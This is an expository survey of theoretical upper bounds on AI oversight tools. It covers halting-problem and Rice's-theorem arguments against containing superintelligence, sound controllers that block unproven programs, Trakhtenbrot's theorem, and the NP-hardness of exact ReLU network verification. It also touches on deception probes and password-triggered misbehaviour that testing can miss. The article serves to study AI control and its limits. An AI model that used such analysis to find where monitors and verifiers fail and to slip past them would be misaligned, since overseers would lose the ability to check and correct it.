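# Upper bounds on what interpretability, monitoring and control tools can achieve for advanced AI

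## What an upper bound on an oversight tool says

People responsible for an AI system can rarely inspect everything it does, so they rely on oversight tools, which are procedures that explain, verify, test, predict, monitor or steer the system. The overseer is the person, program or institution that uses such a tool, and the target system is the AI system being examined. Most research on oversight is about improving the tools. A smaller body of work, drawn largely from theoretical computer science, is about how good they could become in principle. This work mainly produces limit results, which are proofs that no tool of a specified kind gives a specified guarantee for every system of a specified kind.

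| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | the target system, an input, and the output it produced | an account of why, short enough for the overseer to follow |
| Verification | the system's code or weights, and a specification (a precise statement of acceptable behaviour) | yes or no, sometimes with a proof |
| Testing | the system and a set of chosen inputs | a record of outputs, often with an estimated failure rate |
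| Prediction | a description of the system and of a situation | a forecast of what the system will do |
| Monitoring | the running system's actions or internal activity | an alarm, or silence |
| Steering | the system and a desired change | a system that behaves differently |

Some of these procedures are already in everyday use. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists probes and steering vectors among the monitoring and control tools that researchers can develop quickly. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and outputs a score for a property such as deception. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an engineer adds to that activity to push the network's behaviour in a particular direction. Both have definite inputs and outputs, so theorems about procedures in general apply to them.

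### Who asked, and what "impossible" means

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, complained that AI safety research assumes its problem is solvable, although nobody had published a proof or even a rigorous argument that advanced AI can be controlled in principle. He argued that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before investing in it. This is somewhat overstated, since plenty of good work in the field has gone into problems whose status was open. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, concludes more mildly that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence about its difficulty, unless they generate proofs of impossibility.

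Yampolskiy's *Future with AI* (2023), a set of slides for Kentucky legislators, left open whether the control problem is solvable, partially solvable, unsolvable or undecidable. It listed explainability, predictability and verifiability among the "tools for controllability". HorizonOmega's *Limits to Control Workshop* announced a three-day workshop in Louisville in June 2025 and described limits to control as a new field. It named Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry among the researchers taking part. Sandberg's advertised talk on theoretical limits was titled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

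The meaning of an upper bound on an oversight tool depends on what "impossible" means. In *On Doing the Impossible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, separated two uses of the word, "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" and "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had only ever used it in the second, weaker sense, and warned that problems in an unfamiliar domain tend to look impossible until someone has spent a year or two on them. By contrast, engineers understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them obeying known physics makes a perpetual motion machine.

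Yampolskiy adopts the distinction and aims for proof. That standard is demanding because, as Yudkowsky points out in a passage Yampolskiy reproduces, a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, and one counterexample refutes it. A limit result can meet that standard only by defining in advance what counts as an approach, so its conclusion is exactly as strong as its definitions. In *Limits to Control*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Remmelt further requires a "fundamental limit" to be absolute and to rest on the physics or information signalling of the system itself. A theorem about tools meets that requirement only with a further argument that its definitions fit the physical system.

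### The general form and the four choices inside it

Nearly every limit result has the same form: for every tool of kind T, there is a system of kind S on which guarantee G fails.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of an upper bound. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation. The gatekeeper has unlimited time, but it must back every approval with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a fixed procedure can check. If the gatekeeper is sound (it never approves an unsafe program), then there is at least one safe program that it never approves.

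The proof builds that program. The program checks all possible certificates one after another, looking for one that would approve the program itself, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the gatekeeper would have approved an unsafe program, which soundness rules out. So no such certificate exists, the search runs forever, and the safe stays shut, which makes the program safe. Its code is only a fixed number of bits longer than that of the gatekeeper's verifier.

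In this theorem, T is every sound gatekeeper that works from certificates, S is every program, and G is completeness, which means approving all safe programs. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a different T, S and G to show that no fixed formal verifier can certify all the policy-compliant cases above a certain complexity. Changing any of four choices can make such a theorem weaker or false.

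Pérez-Acle's theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m distinct configurations, so after 2^m steps it has either opened the safe or begun to repeat itself. Running it for that long would therefore show whether it ever opens the safe. This is possible in principle, but with 300 bits of memory it would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

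The limits of an oversight tool depend on which property it checks. A gatekeeper can eventually catch every program that opens the safe by running it and waiting. Pérez-Acle shows that this one-sided guarantee is specific to prohibitions. For the rule that every request must eventually get an answer, no certificate-based list can capture exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violators. The same holds for one form of confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds.

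An overseer may want a tool that is sound, complete, or within a tolerated error rate, and the difficulty of achieving these guarantees can differ greatly. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies algorithms that learn to check step-by-step reasoning by choosing from a finite set of candidate verifiers. If the learner may err in both directions, its number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If it must never approve bad reasoning, there are sets on which it can wrongly reject good reasoning almost once per candidate. With 1,024 candidates, the base-2 logarithm is 10, while the sound learner can make 1,023 mistakes.

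An upper bound on an oversight tool depends on the access and resources that its proof gives the overseer. With query-only access, the overseer sees only inputs and outputs, while full access includes the code or weights. Pérez-Acle assumes full access and unlimited time, so the theorem still holds if the overseer gets more transparency or more time. A proof that assumes query-only access doesn't rule out success by an overseer who can read the code or weights. For example, if a program misbehaves only when given a secret password, any realistic number of tests may miss it, but someone who reads the code may find the password there.

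### The order of the quantifiers

A crude gatekeeper might run a program for t steps and approve it if the safe is still shut. Whatever the value of t, it would approve an unsafe program that idles for t steps and then opens the safe.

For any waiting time t, the gatekeeper approves some unsafe program, but no single unsafe program is approved for every t. An unsafe program opens the safe at some definite step, say step 5,000, and any gatekeeper that waits at least that long catches it.

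Even if no verifier works on every AI system, it does not follow that there is an AI system on which no verifier works, though the two claims are easy to confuse in ordinary language. For a yes-or-no question about one fixed program, a correct procedure always exists in the formal sense. One procedure prints "safe" without examining the program, another prints "unsafe", and one of them is right, although this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which. Theorems of this type therefore concern whole families of systems, and the safety of a single deployed model is not undecidable in this sense.

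### Why the proofs count cost

Theorists can establish an upper bound on oversight tools by proving a lower bound on the resources a task requires. If every procedure that accomplishes the task needs at least a certain amount of some resource, then any tool with less of it must fail. Theorists study the task because nobody can list all future tools and rule them out one at a time.

Pérez-Acle considers programs that run for at most T steps and asks whether a given one opens the safe within that time. The gatekeeper can find out by running the program in a sandbox for T steps, and reading the code is not always faster. Consider a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, opening the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and idling otherwise. Any verdict that arrives before the deadline is wrong. A gatekeeper that is right about every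 program must therefore spend on the order of T steps on this one, at least on machines that can simulate one another with only a constant-factor slowdown. A pre-check that is faster on every program must abstain or err on at least one. The program itself is short, since its code needs only about as many bits as it takes to write down T, which is 30 bits when T is a billion.

Undecidability is the extreme case, in which no algorithm can answer correctly for every input, however long it runs. Other proofs give limits in terms of test queries, bits of information or mistakes.

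### Words from computability and complexity theory

A **Turing machine** is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. It can compute anything an ordinary programming language can, so a proof about all Turing machines is also a proof about all programs. A yes-or-no question is **undecidable** if no program answers it correctly on every input. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in the 1930s, and Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

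Theorists usually prove that a problem is hard by **reduction**, a mechanical translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and takes an unsafe action if M halts. The new program is unsafe exactly when M halts, so a perfect safety checker could solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no perfect safety checker exists. To prove hardness, the translation must go from the problem already known to be hard to the one in question.

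For questions that programs can answer, the issue is speed. An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, is about 10³⁰. **P** is the class of yes-or-no problems with polynomial-time algorithms. **NP** is the class in which every yes answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is whether any setting of a circuit's switches turns on its lamp. A setting that works is the certificate, though finding one may take a long search.

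A problem is **NP-hard** if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for them all. Almost all complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this is unproven, so NP-hardness is a lower bound only on the assumption that P does not equal NP. **PSPACE** is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, because a program can try certificates one by one and reuse the same memory. A typical problem in PSPACE is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. A single winning line of play proves little, because the opponent may reply differently.

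Many theorems about AI concern a **ReLU network**, a neural network whose units each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, add a constant, and apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which outputs x if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two units are enough to compute the absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One can check a claim about a ReLU network by considering each combination of on and off units separately, since the network is a plain linear function within each combination. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Because these networks are finite, the usual obstacle to checking them is the amount of computation required.

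All these classes describe the **worst case**, the hardest input of a given size, even if it never comes up in practice. **Average-case** hardness concerns typical inputs and needs a probability distribution to define "typical". The two can differ widely. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that a short test run usually gives the right verdict, and that the difficult cases are programs built to be difficult. Yampolskiy argues that the worst case deserves attention because it determines the resources needed to solve the problem fully, but he grants that anyone can verify a static tic-tac-toe program from its source code. Random programs and tic-tac-toe players do not closely resemble a large trained network, and there is no agreed distribution over the systems that AI developers will build.

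### Five sources of impossibility

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the known theorems by the mechanism behind them and traces most of them to a mismatch in size, such as finite means applied to an infinite domain.

- **Deduction.** Finite rules cannot settle every truth about an infinite domain. Turing's theorem belongs here, as do Gödel's incompleteness theorems on unprovable statements.
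- **Indistinguishability.** Different inner states produce the same observations, so no amount of data separates them. A person's observed choices, for example, fit many combinations of preferences and planning ability.
- **Induction.** Finite experience leaves many models standing. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when one averages uniformly over all possible problems.
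- **Trade-offs.** Several desirable properties cannot hold together, as in Arrow's theorem on voting rules.
- **Intractability.** A solution exists in principle but costs too much time, memory or other resources.

The categories overlap, and the survey lists some results under two of them. Its table has a more useful column, which shows whether each claim has been proved. Rice's theorem is listed as proved. Yampolskiy's uncontrollability result, which relies on giving an AI the order "Disobey!", is listed as proved only "under degenerate conditions", and Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans. They mark the claim that advanced AI is unexplainable as unproved, because the argument for it equates an explanation with a mathematical proof.

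## Checking arbitrary programs: the argument from the halting problem

The best-known argument for a limit on AI oversight starts from the halting problem. Because that problem is undecidable, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do something harmful. The argument applies this limit to advanced AI because an advanced AI is a program. The mathematics is correct, and nearly all of the dispute is over whether a result about arbitrary programs applies to the AI systems that people might build.

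### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program H takes the code of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for p on x. Then we can write another program, G, that takes the code of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own code. G loops forever if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When we run G on its own code, G loops forever if H outputs "halts" for G on that input, and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

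A program can take its own code as input, just as a compiler can compile its own source. Half of the task is still possible despite the proof, because anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it runs forever.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. Suppose a property depends only on a program's behaviour, meaning which output (if any) it gives for each input, and suppose some programs have the property while others do not. Then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

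The proof uses a checker for the property to solve the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property), and let Q be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program M halts on an input x, we write a program N that, on any input y, first runs M on x, discards the result, and then runs Q on y. If M halts on x, N gives the same outputs as Q and so has the property. If M runs forever, N never outputs anything and so lacks the property. A correct checker applied to N would therefore determine whether M halts on x.

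The condition about behaviour matters in practice because some properties of a program's text or inner workings are easy to check, such as whether it has fewer than 100 instructions or stops within five steps. It is also easy to check whether a program contains the instruction that opens the safe, but the program may never reach that instruction.

Harm may also come from an action in the middle of a run, which Rice's theorem does not directly cover because it concerns outputs. Pérez-Acle covers such actions with a result about any rule that judges programs only by their visible actions. Every such rule either permits or forbids the silent program, which runs forever and does nothing visible. In either case, no checkable list of certificates covers every program in the same category as the silent program, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act.

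### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It models a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world as its input D and acts on the world according to its output. A function Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), disables R if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. The containment problem is to compute both functions.

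Their proof writes the earlier reduction from halting to safety checking as a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine. HaltHarm runs T on I, which is harmless in itself, and then executes HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a computable Harm function applied to HaltHarm and the pair (T, I) would decide whether T halts on I. No computable function can do this for every T and I, so the harming problem is undecidable (their Theorem 1).

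R stays the same throughout this proof and only D changes, so the difficulty arises even for one fixed program if the overseer wants a correct answer for every input the program might receive. The proof makes no assumption about how the checker works. Theorem 1 does not need the claim by Alfonseca and colleagues that a checker must simulate R in isolation. That claim is also not true in general, since someone can tell what a one-line program that prints a greeting does by reading it, without running it.

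HaltHarm is not a superintelligence, so Alfonseca and colleagues need further assumptions to get from Theorem 1 to the claim in their title, that superintelligence cannot be contained. They assume that a superintelligent R can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from its description. They also assume that R's possible inputs include everything a universal machine can run, and that R's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. From this they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable. Only this conclusion about superintelligence needs the added assumptions. Theorem 1 holds without them, and so does the claim that no Control function works for all programs, since anyone who saw which programs Control disables could work out the values of Harm.

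As stated, the assumption is too weak for that conclusion, because it covers only what R is able to do. The proof needs an R that actually runs the machine in its input and causes harm if the machine stops. A language model with a code sandbox and no network connection can run any program, but running a program there doesn't cause a harm such as opening a safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) still argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable. That inference also needs an assumption about which programs the system will run and what it will do afterwards, since the ability to run every program determines neither.

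Some real systems do supply the link, though. Suppose an obedient agent has a command line and access to a database, and a user tells it to run an attached program and delete the database once the program finishes. The agent will then delete the database if and only if the program halts. No overseer can correctly predict whether this will happen for every possible program, but an overseer who locks the delete command doesn't need to.

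### Particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks, after press coverage had presented the theorem as a refutation of AI safety research. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but objects that engineers always face a particular program, never an arbitrary one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have formally verified software as complex as an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

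Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take the state of the world as its input. The argument about language is weak, because the program that prints "I am not dangerous" can also be written in a Turing-complete language. Their argument about input is stronger, because a proof of safety has to cover every situation the system might meet, and someone has to state precisely what counts as harm in each.

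CSER also rejects the assumption about arbitrary programs. It argues that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that a system that did so systematically would hardly count as superintelligent. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but they choose their computations for reasons. A designer who forbids arbitrary programs now gives up more than in 2021, since the usefulness of coding agents comes largely from writing and running programs that nobody specified in advance. Designers can still let an agent run arbitrary code while restricting what the code can access.

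Even a single, specific program can be hard to check. Pérez-Acle describes a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so ordinary test runs show nothing wrong, but no one can certify the program without proving the conjecture. CSER is right that engineers rarely write software like this by accident. However, engineers don't write the weights of a large neural network; training produces them, so engineers lack most of the understanding that a programmer builds up while writing code.

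Alfonseca and colleagues use a different example to show how hard small programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all halting machines with the same number of states, leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape. When they wrote, the longest-running five-state machine known to halt ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about 40 others halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, resolved these cases with a computer-checked proof that no halting five-state machine runs longer. One six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before halting. As Alfonseca and colleagues point out, for any fixed number of states some algorithm correctly determines which machines halt on a blank tape. But these algorithms must grow more complex without limit as the number of states increases.

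### Blocking whatever lacks a proof

The formal problem defines "containment" more strictly than ordinary usage does. The controller must allow every harmless execution and disable every harmful one, so it fails if it blocks a single harmless program. Ordinary containment only requires that nothing dangerous gets out, and a controller that achieves this is computable. It could search for a proof of safety for a million steps, allow the program if it finds one, and disable it otherwise. This controller always finishes, and if its proof system is sound, its only mistakes are blocking harmless programs.

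Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions but hold that, even in the best case, deciding whether a machine is harmful leaves a positive error rate, though it can be arbitrarily small. This is true only if refusals count as errors, because the controller just described never approves a program that is harmful by the definition it uses.

Software engineers have relied on controllers of this type for years. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits only extension programs it can prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own safety proof, which the receiving machine only has to check. According to Pérez-Acle, any such controller needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no program it must refuse. The guarantee holds whether or not the list contains other harmless programs.

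How many safe programs a sound controller rejects depends on the programs and on the method of proof. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and sound methods certified 98.2% of them as safe. A cruder rule, which admitted only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere in them, did worse on a different collection, made up of every possible finite machine with a given number of states. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

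For an advanced AI the loss could be much greater. If nobody can find a safety proof for any of the system's useful behaviours, a sound controller blocks all of them. We can't tell from computability theory whether this will happen, because it depends on which useful behaviours have safety proofs that people or machines can find.

An overseer can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the specification. According to Pérez-Acle, checkable evidence can establish compliance with a rule about visible behaviour exactly when a finite record settles whether the program complied. No finite record can show that a program never opens the safe, but one can show that it published a signed statement before acting, since nothing the program does later can undo that. A rule of the second kind is useful only if it has some connection with the harm the overseer cares about.

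A deadline also makes the question decidable, because the overseer can run the program for t steps in isolation. Ethereum, a blockchain on which users run programs, sets a similar limit by capping the computation of each transaction. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, an 8-step run missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24, while a 128-step run missed none at any program length tested. A program can still idle past any deadline and cause harm afterwards, so the guarantee is useful only if the overseer stops the system at step t. The overseer must also supply the program's input. In Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, that input, D, is the state of the world, which a sandbox doesn't contain.

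### Systems that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that nobody can verify arbitrary AI models and proposes building models that have a desired property by construction. Designers would start from a finite set of components proved to have the property and combine them only through operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property. A simple case is an image classifier whose output should be a probability. Adding a final function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees that the output lies in that range, which the training data does not.

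For alignment, the method assumes a judge function J(i, o), which returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i and 0 otherwise. The system runs the model, applies J to the output, and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. The result satisfies J on every input without anyone having to verify the model. The method requires only that the model halts, since otherwise there is no output to judge.

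Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement because each layer performs a fixed number of operations. A language model, however, generates text in a loop until it produces an end marker, which it might never do, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. If they then place the model inside an agent that calls it repeatedly, the whole system is again not guaranteed to stop. Melo and colleagues want a limit on this outer loop too, either as a global step counter or as a parameter inside the model that eventually forces it into a final state.

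They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for running time eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter, because it gives a system a reason to stop only if the system actually maximises that function. It therefore assumes what Melo and colleagues set out to check, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers wrote down.

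Melo and colleagues' claim that halting makes alignment decidable needs another condition, such as the limit on input length in their neural-network example. Without such a limit, consider a program that takes a number n, runs some machine T for n steps, and gives an unacceptable output if T has stopped by then and an acceptable one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but its output is acceptable for every n if and only if T never halts, so no general procedure can check all programs of this type. If inputs have L bits, an overseer can try all 2ᴸ of them. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. For a prompt of 100 characters at 8 bits each, it would take about 10²⁴¹ runs.

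The output filter avoids that drawback because it judges only the outputs that occur. The difficulty is then in defining J, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical problem. When the output is itself a program that somebody will run, a judge that had to decide correctly whether every such program is harmful would face the halting problem again. J therefore has to be conservative here too, and reject code that it cannot show to be harmless.

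### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that considering only finite machines that halt does not avoid the problem. The argument rests on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and a record of which can send messages to which. A first-order sentence makes a claim about the objects with words like "every" and "some", for instance "every computer can send messages to some other computer". Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in all finite structures.

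The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence describing a finite grid that records a correct, halting run of M, with one row for each time step and one column for each tape cell. Such a grid exists if and only if M halts, so the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures if and only if M never halts. A complete list of the sentences true in all finite structures would therefore let us confirm that machines run forever.

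Gumbau Mezquita concludes that certifying safety across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the reply from finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search decides the question for any one fixed finite structure. The general problem is undecidable only because the sizes of the structures have no upper limit. If the overseer knows that the hardware will never exceed a certain size, there are only finitely many configurations, and a search can in principle cover them all. Gumbau Mezquita wants the unlimited guarantee because an AI that modifies itself might turn into any configuration, but on a machine with fixed memory, every possible version of the system is already among the machine's finitely many states.

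Trakhtenbrot's theorem also concerns arbitrary sentences, so CSER's reply applies to it. Computer scientists prove that a particular sorting algorithm works on lists of every finite length, and no theorem rules out a proof that a particular design is safe at every size.

Gumbau Mezquita's second argument is that even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard to check. This claim is about how much computation checking requires, and Gumbau Mezquita overstates it by inferring that no sub-exponential procedure exists if P differs from PSPACE. That assumption would rule out only polynomial-time procedures.

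The halting argument thus rules out some checkers and leaves others untouched:

| Question | Can one program answer it in every case? | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Does this program ever cause harm? | No | Simulation can confirm harm, but nothing confirms safety in every case |
| Does it cause harm within t steps? | Yes | The answer can cost about t steps and doesn't cover step t + 1 |
| Is this a valid proof that the program is safe? | Yes | Many safe programs come without a proof |
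| Does this always-halting program misbehave on some input of any length? | No | Limiting inputs to L bits makes it decidable, with up to 2ᴸ runs |
| Is this design safe on finite machines of every size? | No | Particular designs may still have a proof |
| Does this program, limited to m bits of memory, ever cause harm? | Yes | Finding out by simulation can take about 2ᵐ steps |

### What the finite reply costs

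Every real computer has finite memory, so the last row of the table covers every real AI system, as long as everything the system can read and write counts as memory. Strictly speaking, the halting problem therefore never applies to a physical machine. Limited memory can even make a hard question manageable. If the Goldbach program stores its numbers in 64 bits and stops when they overflow, it checks numbers only up to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is less than five times as far as people have already searched.

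Few systems are small enough to check by going through every possible state. One gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, which gives about 2^(8 billion) possible states, a number with roughly 2.4 billion digits. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a reasonable limit for a tractable check. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would take two weeks to complete that many. If the same computer had been running since the Big Bang, it would have completed about 2¹¹⁸ steps, enough to go through every state of a memory of just under 15 bytes.

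Memory is much less of a problem for the check. Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, but to find out whether a program ever opens the safe, it is enough to run a copy of it alongside a counter that stops at 2ᵐ. This takes about twice the memory of the original. It is less clear whether another method could save time. Pérez-Acle's lower bound for deadlines applies to a checker that must correctly determine, for every program, whether that program opens the safe within 2ᵐ steps. Such a checker needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some program whose code length is only proportional to m. But that program runs the checker on itself, so it may need more than m bits of memory, and the bound therefore does not apply to a checker that only has to handle programs with m bits of memory. Proving that this more limited checker also needs exponential time would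 show that P differs from PSPACE, which is an open problem. The bound also leaves open how long it takes to check one given neural network, because the network contains no copy of its checker.

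## Checking one given neural network: how the cost grows

The arguments from self-reference don't apply to a single neural network with fixed weights, but checking one can still take a great deal of computation. Most of the known lower bounds concern ReLU networks, and most rest on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. In October 2026 AI systems refuted one of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so it now matters which assumption each bound rests on.

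### Exact verification and its NP-hardness

An exact verifier takes a ReLU network, a box of inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input) and a threshold τ. It returns "safe" if the network's output is at most τ for every input in the box, and "unsafe" otherwise, so it is both sound and complete. Many practical requirements fit this form. Suppose an image classifier must not misclassify a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign after small changes to the pixels. The box contains all the slightly changed images, the output is the speed-limit score minus the stop-sign score, and τ is 0.

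An "unsafe" answer has a short certificate, an input whose output exceeds τ, while a "safe" answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who built an early exact verifier called Reluplex, proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

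*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a compact version of the reduction. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for a formula's variables that satisfy every clause. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal's value is the input x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one.

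Each clause gets four ReLU units. Three of them, one per literal, compute ReLU(literal − 1/2), and each has output weight 2/3. A true literal therefore adds 1/3 to the output and a false one adds nothing. The fourth unit computes ReLU(average of the three literals − 1/3) and has output weight −1, which cancels the excess when more than one literal is true:

| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | From the fourth unit | Clause total |
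|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

With m clauses, the output at any true-or-false input is thus (m − number of unsatisfied clauses)/3.

The reduction requires that no fractional input in the box give a higher output than the best 0/1 input, and none does. Soltanalian rewrites the output as a sum over clauses. Each clause contributes the average of its literals, capped at 1/3, minus a penalty equal to one third of the total distance between each literal's variable and the nearer of 0 and 1. With every input at 1/2, for example, each clause contributes 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Moving an input away from 0 or 1 can raise the average in an unsatisfied clause, but by no more than it raises the penalty. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 (and 1/2 up to 1) therefore never lowers the output, so the maximum over the whole box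 is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied.

For example, three variables give eight possible clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate, from "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" to "not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃". Any assignment violates exactly one of them. If all three variables are false, the clause without negations fails and the other seven hold. The network for the formula containing all eight clauses has 32 ReLU units and a maximum of (8 − 1)/3 = 7/3, so a verifier with τ = 5/2 must answer "safe". If we replace the clause without negations with a second copy of one of the others, setting all variables to false satisfies every clause, the maximum rises to 8/3, and the correct answer becomes "unsafe".

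In general, the output exceeds m/3 − 1/6 for some input exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every problem in NP. Trying every assignment is easy with three variables, which have only eight, but impractical with 300, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. It also extends NP-hardness results for the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can magnify a change in its input. Similar hardness results exist for finding short explanations of a network's output.

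### Random noise on the weights

These hard networks may depend on exact coincidences among their weights. Trained weights are irregular, so a little randomness might make verification easy. Linear programming offers a precedent. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for it, can take exponentially long on specially built inputs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed in 2004 that its expected running time becomes polynomial once small random noise is added to the input. Their approach, smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the worst possible instance and then averages only over the noise.

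Soltanalian applies smoothed analysis to verification. An adversary picks a network, and independent Gaussian noise is then added to every weight and bias before they are rounded. The theorem rules out any exact verifier whose expected running time is polynomial for every network the adversary might pick. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

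The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. This is somewhat stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, because it also rules out fast randomised algorithms for NP-complete problems. Most complexity theorists believe it too.

The proof needs a large gap between safe and unsafe networks. In the eight-clause example the maximum is only 1/6 from the threshold, and in a large network the combined noise on thousands of weights would far exceed that. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10, and a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60 ≈ 0.017m on each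 side. The proof also bounds how far the noise can move the output, and this bound averages about 0.009m. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the average bound at every size. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(−m/8).

A fast verifier for noisy networks would yield a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm would build the network, add the noise, run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time, and read the answer from its output. Its total probability of failure would be below one third, so NP would be contained in BPP.

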